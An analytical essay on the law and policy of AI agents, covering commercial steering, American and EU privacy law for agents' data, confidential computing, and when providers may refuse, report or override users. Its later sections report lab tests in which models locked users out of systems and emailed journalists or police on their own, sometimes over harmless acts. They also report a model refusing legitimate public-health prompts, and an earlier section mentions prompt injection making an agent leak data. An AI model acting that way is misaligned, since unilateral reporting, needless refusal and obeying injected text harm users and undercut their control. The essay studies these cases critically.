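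The experiments show that steering takes little effort and is easy to miss, but not that the main agent providers do it. The most convincing evidence would come from a provider that receives commissions on some sales. It could withhold all information about commissions from the agent for a random half of its users, and send both halves to the same sellers. If the halves paid similar prices for similar products, the information about commissions would probably not be affecting the agent's choices. If one half paid more, the difference would be the average cost of steering to a user. A preference trained into the model would affect both halves equally, so the provider would also have to compare the model with a version trained without that preference.

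Outsiders could run a similar test if they knew which sellers paid the agent's provider and when the payments began. They could give a live agent the same errands from many accounts before and after that date, and compare its choices with those of an agent whose provider had no such deal. To test whether Amazon's agent favours Amazon, they would need pairs of offers that differ only in the seller. Either test would need repeating, because the next model update could change the result.

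## Who may read what an agent sees

An agent renewing a user's car insurance can choose the best policy and still harm the user through what it reads. It searches years of email, and the text goes to the agent provider and usually to a model provider. Either company may want to use the text. Police may demand it for an investigation, or an opponent in a lawsuit as evidence. American law treats these as separate problems and protects users best against the police.

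### The Stored Communications Act

The main federal statute on stored messages is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which applies to two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages. The Congressional Research Service (2022) gives mobile phone companies, email companies and social media platforms as examples. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public, as some companies did in the 1980s for businesses without a large computer. One company can be both. Pervaiz (2026) notes that other surveillance laws also rely on these definitions, so how AI companies are classified matters beyond this Act.

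The Act limits what providers may disclose voluntarily. Under section 2702, which Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121* reprints, a company serving the public may not "knowingly divulge" the contents of stored communications to anyone. The exceptions include consent, emergencies and certain reports to the police. The rule is looser for other records, such as login times. A provider may not volunteer them to the government, but it could sell them to an advertiser without violating the Act.

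Section 2703 covers disclosures that the government compels:

| What the police want | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Messages that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less | A warrant |
| Older messages, or contents that a remote computing service holds | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order with notice to the user |
| Other records, such as the addresses a user has emailed | A court order based on specific facts |
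| Name, address, payment details and login times | A subpoena |

McCutcheon (2024) considers the 180-day rule unconstitutional. In 2010, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment protects email from warrantless searches, and large companies have since insisted on warrants for all contents. Pell and Salgado (2026) propose in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that Congress require a warrant for everything in the first two rows.

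In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, a March 2026 lecture, Pfefferkorn argues that the Act covers conversations with software, although Congress did not have them in mind. For more than 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though the website is only a computer. They have also treated words typed into search boxes and online forms as contents. A prompt is much like those words, and the model's reply also conveys the substance of a communication. AI companies would therefore be one or both kinds of provider. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* also names OpenAI among the companies the 1986 law covers.

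The argument is persuasive for chats, but the Act's protection has gaps that matter for agents. A remote computing service must keep contents secret only if it holds them solely to provide storage or processing and has no authority to look at them for other purposes. A provider whose terms let it use chats for advertising might not qualify. In July 2024, a California appeals court accepted similar reasoning about Snap and Meta. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, warned that the ruling removed the Act's limits on disclosure for such platforms. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, but only Congress can change the federal wording it relied on.

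Another gap arises when a start-up rents a model, because the model provider's customer is then the start-up, not the person renewing the insurance. The Act lets the customer of a remote computing service consent to disclosure, so the start-up might be able to authorise the model provider to hand over a user's emails. The California telegraph customer who lost because he was not legally the "sender" had much the same problem.

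### Warrants for AI chats

The first known federal search warrant for ChatGPT data became public in October 2025. Pfefferkorn (2025) describes the case in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the administrator of several child abuse websites, who mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. Investigators then asked OpenAI to identify the account that had produced them and to provide that person's other conversations and payment details, and OpenAI responded with a spreadsheet.

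The prompts served as a means of identifying the user, though they appeared to have nothing to do with the alleged crimes, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

In January 2026 the FBI obtained a warrant for a known suspect's conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that the man was accused of harassing a couple. His prompts had generated about 200 sexual videos of a woman who resembled the wife. He also allegedly used Grok to write a complaint about the husband to the husband's employer.

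In both cases investigators got a warrant. The affidavit in the OpenAI case cited the Stored Communications Act, which suggests the government thinks the Act applies, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the investigator may just have copied the wording from a template. OpenAI's policy is to disclose content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is less clear because it also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

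Government requests for OpenAI's user data were still rare in the company's last report before the first warrant for such data became public. OpenAI received 71 requests in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. Governments would have more reason to seek data from an agent provider than from a chatbot company, because one warrant could reach the user's questions, copies of their mail and a record of what they bought.

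### Searching everyone's prompts

The OpenAI warrant concerned one person. But if a company can find the account that entered a given sentence, it may also be able to list every account that asked about a given subject. Pfefferkorn calls a demand for such a list a "reverse prompt warrant". Police could ask an agent provider to name everyone who had used its agent to search their mail for a certain address.

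Police have made similar demands for location data. Officers investigating a 2019 bank robbery in Virginia had no suspect, so they asked Google which phones had been within 150 metres of the bank. Google searched the records of more than 500 million users, found 19 devices, and eventually gave police three names. One was Okello Chatrie, who was later convicted. The other two apparently had nothing to do with the robbery.

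On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States*, by six votes to three, that obtaining phone users' location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The government had relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company such as a bank. The majority said that phone users have not "truly shared" their location just because an app needs it. It compared location records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

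An agent handles exactly those things. The government also argued that using Google's location service was a choice, since only about a third of account holders had turned it on. The majority thought constitutional rights shouldn't depend on how popular an app is. That reasoning helps users of AI agents, who are still a small minority. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, Solove (2026) reads the decision as protecting records that people keep with another company for their own purposes. An agent's memory of its user's preferences seems to qualify.

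Justice Alito pointed to a weakness in this position in his dissent, writing that Google was no "neutral custodian" because it used location data for its own business, including advertising. The majority rejected his conclusion. But a court that wanted to limit *Chatrie* could say that a provider that trains its models on users' mail has received that mail for its own benefit and is more like the bank. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, would have avoided this problem by treating the data as the user's property, which it remains even if the user lets a company use it for some purposes.

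The justices did not decide whether the warrant was valid. That question matters more for reverse prompt warrants than the one they decided, because a judge may sign a warrant for a search of everyone's prompts. The supreme courts of Colorado and Pennsylvania had already disagreed about searches of everyone's Google queries, with only Colorado's finding the queries private. NACDL's *Chatrie v. United States*, an advisory from an association of defence lawyers, argues that AI prompts are not materially different from search queries and that lawyers should now challenge rulings like Pennsylvania's.

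In *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, Lopez (2026) expects judges to weaken the protection gradually. Judges usually consider whether a search was reasonable after it has found evidence against the defendant in front of them, and they may not weigh the privacy of the other people it exposed. Google had been stricter than judges, objecting that about 3,000 signed warrants were too broad, and police did not pursue 2,500 of them.

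Relying on companies is still risky because they can change their policies. OpenAI says a request must "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, which would exclude most reverse prompt warrants, but no law requires OpenAI to keep that rule. Google's solution is more durable. In July 2025 it moved location histories onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer reverse warrants for that data.

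### When someone else's lawsuit reaches the chats

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so *Chatrie* gives users little direct help against private litigants. The Stored Communications Act helps users more, because courts have generally held that a private party can't use a subpoena to make a covered provider hand over the contents of someone's messages. Didwania (2023) compares this protection with the old telegraph secrecy statutes and argues that Congress, not the courts, should authorize any wider disclosure. But the Act does not stop an insurer from suing a user and demanding the same messages from the user directly.

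A user's chats can also become evidence in a lawsuit the user has no part in. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete, because they might show the chatbot reproducing newspaper articles. OpenAI normally erased chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, but for several months it had to keep many of them. The order did not cover some business customers, including those whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in late September 2025.

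The publishers then obtained an order for 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld it in January 2026, citing the smaller sample, the removal of those details and restrictions on who could see the chats. These precautions would be harder to apply to an agent's logs. The email about the accident may identify the user's sister even without her name, because it describes the crash, the car and the family.

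In the January order, the court also said that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to OpenAI. Five months later, the Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning for location data. That ruling makes it harder to assume that people give up their privacy by using an online service, but it doesn't directly conflict with the January order, because it concerned a police search and the order concerned evidence in a private lawsuit.

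### Chats with Claude and the case for an AI privilege

A legal privilege lets someone withhold even relevant communications from a court. In *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge in New York considered whether attorney-client privilege covered a defendant's chats with Claude. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors, had used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home.

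Rakoff held that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude. He found that attorney-client privilege did not protect them, in part because Claude is not a lawyer. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to use conversations for training and disclose them to others, including regulators. And Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, since Claude's responses state that it cannot give any. Rakoff found that a separate protection for documents that lawyers prepare for litigation did not apply either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked him to create the chats. He suggested that the answer might differ if they had.

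The point about confidentiality is the least convincing. Email companies also reserve the right to disclose messages in legal disputes, yet lawyers and clients use email without losing their privilege. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) contrasts the ruling with a Michigan civil case in which a federal court protected a self-represented litigant's use of ChatGPT.

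For agents, a footnote in *Heppner* may matter most. Rakoff wrote that even if Heppner had typed in privileged information from his lawyers, he would have given up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. A user who asks an agent to search their mailbox for "accident" might send it a lawyer's letter without knowing that the search would find one. Treating that as a decision to waive the privilege would be unfair. Courts or legislatures could avoid this by deciding that a privileged message stays privileged when an agent processes it for its user.

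During the dispute over deleted chats, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" and said that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. People ask chatbots about illness, divorce and crime, and those who can't afford a lawyer have the most to lose if their questions become evidence.

Opponents reply that privileges hide relevant evidence and so should be narrow. Rakoff quotes the legal scholar Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", for example with a professional who owes fiduciary duties and can face discipline. A statutory duty of loyalty would weaken that objection, but software still would not be a licensed professional. An AI privilege could also protect companies from scrutiny by keeping their chat logs out of lawsuits against them.

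The case for a broad privilege is weaker for agents than for chatbots. Much of what an agent records is a transaction, such as a payment or a statement to an insurer about past accidents. The insurer needs that record if it has to prove that the user lied, and the user needs it if the agent chose a more expensive policy to earn a commission.

### What the provider may do for itself

The Stored Communications Act mostly regulates disclosure. It does little to stop a provider from using what it already holds, because its ban on unauthorised access exempts anything the provider authorises. If an agent provider mined the insurance emails to sell advertising, the main limits would therefore be its own terms, state privacy laws and the FTC's rules against deception.

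Those terms vary by product and change often. In 2025 OpenAI trained on consumers' chats unless they opted out, but did not train on business customers' data by default. In August Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, which it would keep for up to five years if they agreed and 30 days if they refused. In October Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertising, except in the European Union, the UK and South Korea. These policies predate Dots and Muse, and a promise about a chatbot does not necessarily cover an agent with access to a mailbox.

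Long retention increases the other risks. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that police and private litigants will eventually seek any large store of user data. A provider that deletes an email after finding the policy number has much less to give them. The provider still needs some record of what the agent did, but a record that the agent sent a cancellation letter on Tuesday need not contain the whole mailbox.

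European law is stricter about messages in transit. Article 5 of the 2002 ePrivacy Directive requires EU countries to prohibit anyone other than the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the consent of "the users concerned". The plural suggests both sender and recipient must agree. Since 2020, the directive's rules have covered internet-based email and messaging services as well as traditional telephone companies.

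But the directive might not protect most of what an agent reads. According to its preamble, the transmission of an email ends when the recipient collects it from the server. Article 5 could therefore cover an agent that sorts new mail before the user has seen it, but probably not one that searches for last year's policy. The old emails are covered instead by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's rights. A provider would find it easier to justify reading the sister's email to renew the policy than using it to train a model.

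### People who never chose the agent

The user at least accepted the provider's terms, but the sister may not know that an agent exists. If the user allows training on their data, that data includes her words.

Under American law, a woman who emails her brother has few ways to object if his AI agent reads the message. The Stored Communications Act lets a user authorise access to any message "intended for that user", so her brother can let the agent read her email. She could not easily challenge a police search of his account either, because Fourth Amendment rights are personal and she has already sent the message. These rules make some sense, since her brother could always have shown the email to a friend or an insurance broker. But the company running the agent may keep a searchable copy and use it to improve a product, which a friend would not normally do.

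Wiretap laws offer more protection when the agent listens live. Federal law generally allows recording if one participant consents, but California and several other states require everyone's consent. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had called Verizon and other companies alleged that a Google AI tool had listened to and transcribed their calls without permission. Google argued that it only provided a tool to the businesses. In February 2025 a federal judge in California let the case proceed because Google allegedly had the capability to use the calls for its own purposes, such as training its models, whether or not it had done so. Other judges have been more willing to treat such a vendor like its customer's tape recorder.

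A lawsuit filed that August, *Brewer v. Otter.ai*, is closer to the sister's situation. Justin Brewer had no account with Otter, which sells an AI notetaker for online meetings, but joined a Zoom call that the notetaker was transcribing. He alleges that Otter relied on its customer to get everyone else's permission and used the recordings for training. His claims are unproven, but the case shows how a provider can make its user responsible for other people's consent.

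Email has a longer history in court. Google used to scan Gmail messages to target advertising, and people who did not use Gmail sued over the scanning of messages they had sent to Gmail users. In 2013 Judge Lucy Koh rejected the argument that anyone who writes to a Gmail user consents to the scanning. But the following year she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a group, because the court would have had to examine what each person knew about it. This makes a right based on consent hard to enforce when millions of correspondents have each lost very little.

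Consent is also a poor rule in practice, because nobody could use an agent that had to ask every sender before searching a mailbox. A limit on use would protect the sister without her having to do anything. The provider could use her email for her brother's errand but not for training, advertising or a profile of her. The draft AI AGENT Act comes close to this limit.

### Encrypted messages

Some people choose a messaging service because no company can read what they write on it. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device scrambles a message and only the recipient's device has the key. WhatsApp and Signal use it, so neither company can read the messages it delivers.

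An agent needs the readable text of messages to work with them. If the user asks a cloud-based agent to summarise a Signal conversation, the phone decrypts the messages and the agent sends a copy to its provider. The provider then holds readable messages that Signal never had, even though nobody has broken the encryption. In a group chat, one member's agent can expose everyone else's messages, including ones they had set to disappear.

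Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows took regular screenshots so that users could search what they had seen on their computers. Signal objected to this kind of copying and in 2025 began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, using a setting meant for copy-protected films. The block protected correspondents, but it could also prevent users from showing their own messages to an assistant they trusted. A law that gave agents access to everything their users can see would have to specify whether Signal could still block screenshots. The principle of proportional restriction that Pattison and colleagues propose might let Signal block agents that send messages to the cloud but not those that keep them on the phone.

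### Processing that the provider cannot read

Running the model on the user's own device is the simplest way to keep the provider from reading the user's messages. The phone stores the model, decrypts the messages as usual, and runs the model on its own chip, so no text leaves the phone. The provider has no copy to train on or give to the police.

Researchers can inspect the app and watch what the phone sends over the network. If the phone sends nothing while the app summarises a message, that is good evidence that the text stayed on the phone. But traffic is usually encrypted, and an app could send the data later or start sending it after an update. Phones also run smaller models than data centres do, and the insurance errand requires some disclosure because the insurer needs the accident history before it can quote a price. Local storage also does not keep out someone who seizes the device,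 as the FBI's search of Heppner's home showed.

Confidential computing is an attempt to get similar privacy from a more powerful model in a data centre. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing use versions of it. In a typical design, it works as follows:

1. The server's chip creates a protected area of memory, which the company's other software and staff are not supposed to be able to read.
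2. When the server loads its software into this area, the hardware calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The chip signs the hash with a secret key. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the hash with a public list of approved software versions.
5. If they match, the phone encrypts the request so that only the protected area can open it.
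6. The model runs there and sends back an encrypted answer, and the software then deletes the request.

The public list makes secret changes harder. If a court or an executive wanted a version that kept copies, the company would have to publish that version's hash before users' phones would accept it. Outside researchers could then notice the new version and, if the company had released the code, look for the change.

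Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is safe. Someone still has to examine it, and a company may publish only part of the source code. Users must also trust the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from protected environments on Intel and AMD servers. An attacker could use those keys to forge an attestation. The attack requires physical access to the server. Outside hackers rarely have that access, but a data centre's operator does.

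Confidential computing also doesn't control what the agent does with the messages. A prompt injection could cause an agent on a protected server to email the accident history to a stranger. Each tool and website the agent contacts may keep a copy of what it receives. The attestation would still be valid if training had biased the model toward the $1,210 policy.

### How much of the telegraph rule still works

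Telegraph operators also read every message, so secrecy did not depend on keeping the message out of the intermediary's sight. But operators only had to recognise the letters, not understand the message. A merchant could write in code, as Frank Primrose did, and the telegraph company would still deliver it. The user of an AI agent can't protect themselves this way, because the agent has to understand an insurer's letter to act on it.

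Rules that only prohibit disclosure, like Iowa's telegraph law, also fit agents badly, because an agent often has to disclose something to finish its task, such as telling a new insurer about the user's past claims. Pennsylvania's law is a better model because it also prohibited using a message's contents without consent. Under such a rule, an agent provider could still read the user's whole mailbox, as long as it used what it read only for the user's tasks.

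The Pennsylvania law accepted consent from either the sender or the recipient. That rule was reasonable for a telegram between two merchants, but here it would let the brother waive his sister's privacy by clicking "agree". A modern version could let him authorise only the errand.

A rule on who may read what an agent sees would also have to cover what the agent remembers. A telegraph company filed each message separately, whereas an agent may remember that the user's sister knows who was driving and mention it a year later, when the user asks for help with a claim. It is debatable whether using the information this way is part of the original task. The user may find it helpful, but the sister would probably be horrified. A reasonable compromise would let an agent remember such things only for its own user, in a form the user can see and delete.

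Dwight thought that when an operator wilfully revealed a telegram, the customer could sue only the operator. An agent provider has no employee to blame when its software misuses a message, so a secrecy rule for agents would have to make the provider liable.

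## When a provider may refuse, report or override a user

An agent that reads a user's mail to renew a car insurance policy may find evidence that the user is about to lie to the insurer. Its provider could close the user's account, report the user, or have the agent refuse to fill in the form. Telegraph companies had fewer choices because they had to send lawful messages even if they disapproved of them.

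### The telegraph company as censor

In September 1874 a man named Ferguson handed in a telegram at Francesville, Indiana, asking a man in Lafayette to send "four girls, on first train" to tend a fair. Western Union did not send it, and Ferguson sued for the state's $100 penalty. The company replied that both men had bad reputations and that it had good reason to believe the girls were prostitutes.

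In *Western Union Telegraph Co. v. Ferguson* (1877), Judge Howk wrote for the Indiana Supreme Court that no law made the company "a censor of public or private morals". If the customer had paid and the language was decent, the company had to send the message.

The ruling was narrower than that phrase suggests. The trial court had let the company try to prove that the telegram actually had an illegal purpose, and the jury sided with Ferguson. The Supreme Court had to decide only whether reasonable suspicion was a defence, and held that it was not. Ferguson still lost, because he had not proved that the company ran a public telegraph line in Indiana or that he had handed in this message.

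A Georgia case of 1891 was a clearer test. A speculator in futures (contracts to buy or sell goods later) received a telegram asking whether to "draw for more bonus", and wired back to do so if necessary. Western Union took his money but failed to deliver the reply, and argued that such speculation was gambling.

Chief Justice Bleckley, in *Gray v. Western Union Telegraph Co*, agreed that it was grossly immoral, but in Georgia it was neither a crime nor a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). A company could reject a telegram for its subject only if sending it might expose the company or its staff to prosecution or a lawsuit. If a telegram was ambiguous, the law would excuse the company for sending it, so the company had to give the sender the benefit of the doubt. In a 1914 Arkansas case, Judge Kirby accepted that companies could refuse obscene or slanderous messages, but held that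 they could not refuse a message because the sender wanted to report an agent to his superior.

In *Inviolability of Telegraphic Correspondence*, Cooley compared the telegraph operator to a postmaster, who may not hold back a letter because of its purpose. He added that a legislature could allow companies to refuse immoral telegrams, as some already had.

Congress wrote an exception of this kind for gambling in 1961. The rule, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2011), works as follows:

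1. A law enforcement agency notifies a carrier in writing that someone is using its service, or will use it, to send or receive illegal gambling information.
2. The carrier gives the subscriber reasonable notice and cuts off the service.
3. Nobody can sue or prosecute the carrier for complying.
4. The subscriber can ask a court or agency to keep the service on or restore it.

The U.S. Code still contained this rule in July 2026. It is hard on subscribers, since the police can send the notice without a judge's approval. But because the law defines the exception, the telephone company only has to apply it and doesn't have to decide whether gambling is wrong, or even whether this customer is a gambler.

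### Why agents are harder to bind

Western Union would have relayed Ferguson's request for somebody else to act on, whereas an AI agent carries out the request itself. If the user tells it to give the insurer a false account of the accident, the agent types the false statement into the form. Bleckley's test would already excuse a provider that refused, because helping with fraud could expose it to a lawsuit. A rule copied from Georgia would therefore still let agent providers refuse many requests.

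An agent may also have much better evidence of its user's intentions than a telegraph company had. Bleckley thought telegraph companies could not stop to investigate their customers' motives, and Georgia even made them accept messages in cipher. An agent that has searched the mailbox may have read the sister's email about who was really driving. That doesn't make its judgement reliable, since the sister could be mistaken or joking.

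Liability gives providers a further reason to refuse. American tort law generally requires people to take reasonable care when their actions might help someone else do harm, such as when they lend a car to a reckless driver. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty* warns that this principle could push the makers of smart devices and AI apps to monitor and report their customers. A legislature that required agents to serve everyone would have to decide who pays for the resulting harm. Providers would pay for acts they were not allowed to refuse unless the legislature gave them immunity, in which case victims might have nobody to sue except a user with no money.

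A provider might also refuse a lawful task because its agent could do it badly. For example, it might not let the agent manage someone's insulin pump, even if it has no moral objection. The closest precedent is a carrier's right to refuse dangerous cargo, though with agents the provider usually holds most of the evidence about the danger.

### Usage policies and closed accounts

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three kinds of restriction on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow certain values, so it may decline a request. Separate safeguards look for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy, a contract that lists prohibited uses.

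These restrictions can block legitimate requests. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. An ordinary subscriber with a good reason for an unusual request would be unlikely to get that much help.

OpenAI's consumer terms in 2025 let it suspend people who broke its rules or whose use "could cause harm", a broad standard. Suspended users had some protection because they could appeal to its support staff, but the company wrote the rules, judged the breach and heard the appeal. By contrast, a telegraph customer who was refused service could go to court and ask for $100.

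### When a provider calls the police

Police can compel a provider to hand over chats, usually with a warrant. A provider may also contact the police itself. In August 2025 OpenAI said that when users seemed to be planning to hurt other people, it sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who could close the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. At that time it did not report people who were a danger only to themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

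A case in British Columbia tested the requirement that a threat be imminent. In June 2025 OpenAI closed the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge over conversations about gun violence. Employees discussed telling the Canadian police, but the company decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 the user killed eight people. OpenAI then contacted the police, and later said that it would have reported the account under its revised criteria. The killings came about eight months after the ban, so the company may have been right that nothing was imminent in June, but a report might still have saved lives.

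Some people think the law should require such reports. The model is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court case about a patient who told his psychotherapist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. Most states now expect therapists to warn or protect potential victims. The Volokh Conspiracy post discusses an article that would extend this duty to AI therapy apps. The post calls the extension legally plausible but questions *Tarasoff* itself, because the ruling holds therapists liable for harm they did nothing to cause.

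The argument for a duty to report is that the provider may be the only one who knows about the danger. The main argument against it is the number of false alarms. Suppose that 100 of an agent's 10 million users are planning violence, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than 1% of flagged users would be dangerous. Human reviewers could remove many mistakes, but if the law punished providers only for failing to report, reviewers would tend to report anyone they were unsure about.

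Congress has already imposed a narrower duty on providers, which must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse when they learn of it but don't have to search for it. The statute specifies the material, which leaves less to the provider's judgement than a term like "dangerous" would.

A duty to look for threats would be more intrusive for agents than for chatbots, because a mailbox contains messages written by other people. The provider might report the sister, who never accepted its usage policy and has no account through which to appeal.

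### Agents that report on their own

Under OpenAI's policy, people decide whether to call the police. In laboratory tests, some models have contacted outsiders on their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described tests in which the model came across serious wrongdoing by its users. When the model could run commands on a computer and had instructions to take initiative or act boldly, it often took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic said that earlier models had done this too, though less readily.

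Later that year Kushal Agrawal and three colleagues tested whether models from several companies would report staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between companies. Telling the model to act morally raised the rate substantially, while giving it a more complicated assignment, or more tools and a detailed procedure to follow, lowered it. Whether an agent reports its user may therefore depend on a sentence in the provider's instructions or on how complicated its task is.

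In tests Anthropic published in October 2025, some models also tried to report plainly harmless acts as wrongdoing, such as releasing clean water into the ocean. All of these models are older than Dots and Muse, and companies may have trained newer ones not to do this.

American agency law has long let human agents reveal that their principal is committing a crime, so an absolute ban on reporting would be stricter for software than for a broker. The stricter rule is reasonable because a broker can ask the client for an explanation and may be sued for a malicious accusation, while one model can misread messages in the same way across thousands of mailboxes. The provider could instead have its agent stop, tell the user why, and leave any report to human reviewers. An agent that wrote to the police from the user's own email account would probably also break the draft AI AGENT Act's rule against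 departing from the user's directions.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

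The Pentagon objected to a private company limiting what the military could lawfully do. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, an official said the boundaries of the two exceptions were unclear, and the military could not negotiate each use or risk Claude unexpectedly blocking one. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may decline the government's business but argues that it may not become part of military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations.

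Anthropic objected to autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be grave. This resembles a carrier's refusal of dangerous cargo. The company objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. That is closer to the censorship Howk rejected, because the company was putting its judgement in place of the legislature's. Still, "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date and the customer's own lawyers interpret it.

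At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with it. The Pentagon had accepted OpenAI's safety limits, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic to take Trump's Pentagon to court over AI dispute*. If so, the Pentagon did not object to every limit a supplier might set.

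The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic's challenges to them went to different courts. On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. The statute before her concerns sabotage by an "adversary". Lin found no reason to expect sabotage, because Anthropic could not see, change or shut down Claude once the Pentagon was running it. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

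A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate how a product works. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform when needed. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance the risks.

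On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

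Neither court held that an AI company must serve every lawful use. They considered whether a customer could exclude a supplier that refused to, and how harshly. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act came closest to a carrier's duty to serve. The dispute is a poor guide to how a provider should treat an ordinary subscriber, who can't shut it out of a market. But it does show that a supplier's limits look more like a veto when the customer has no alternative. The official who spoke to Axios conceded that other companies' models were behind Claude for specialised government work.

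### Three rules for the same requests

A legislature could make providers serve all lawful uses. It could let them refuse only under published rules that they apply evenly, with notice and an appeal. Or it could leave refusals to their discretion, as American law mostly does now.

| Request to an agent | Serve all lawful uses | Published rules, notice and appeal | Full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
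| Send the old insurer a rude but truthful complaint | Must send it | Must send it unless a published rule forbids rudeness | May refuse |
| Give the new insurer a false account of the accident | May refuse, because it is fraud | May refuse, and must tell the user why | May refuse without a reason |
| Place a legal bet | Must place it | May refuse if it refuses everyone's bets | May refuse this user and serve the next |
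| Find out when a neighbour's house is empty | Must help unless the purpose is clearly criminal | May refuse under a rule about watching people, but must hear the user's explanation | May refuse, or close the account |

A duty to serve all lawful uses protects unpopular users best and is the closest to *Ferguson*. Its weakness is that a user's purpose may be unclear. Someone who asks when a neighbour is home may want to deliver a parcel or commit a burglary, and Bleckley would have given them the benefit of the doubt. That was tolerable for a telegraph company, which would only have passed on the question, but an agent might spend an hour studying the neighbour's posts and produce a timetable of when the house is empty.

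Full discretion lets a provider act quickly when it discovers a new danger, and the people it turns away may be able to switch to a competitor. But discretion also lets a provider present a commercial refusal, such as cutting off a business rival, as a safety decision. Officials may also find it easier to privately pressure a company that never has to explain its refusals.

Published rules would make both kinds of abuse easier to detect. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft law would require model providers to publish their reasons for refusing service. But the provider would still write the rules, and could keep most of its discretion by making them vague. Very precise rules would be easier to evade. Notifying users can also warn criminals, so a provider would need permission to delay notice when the police are investigating or someone is in danger.

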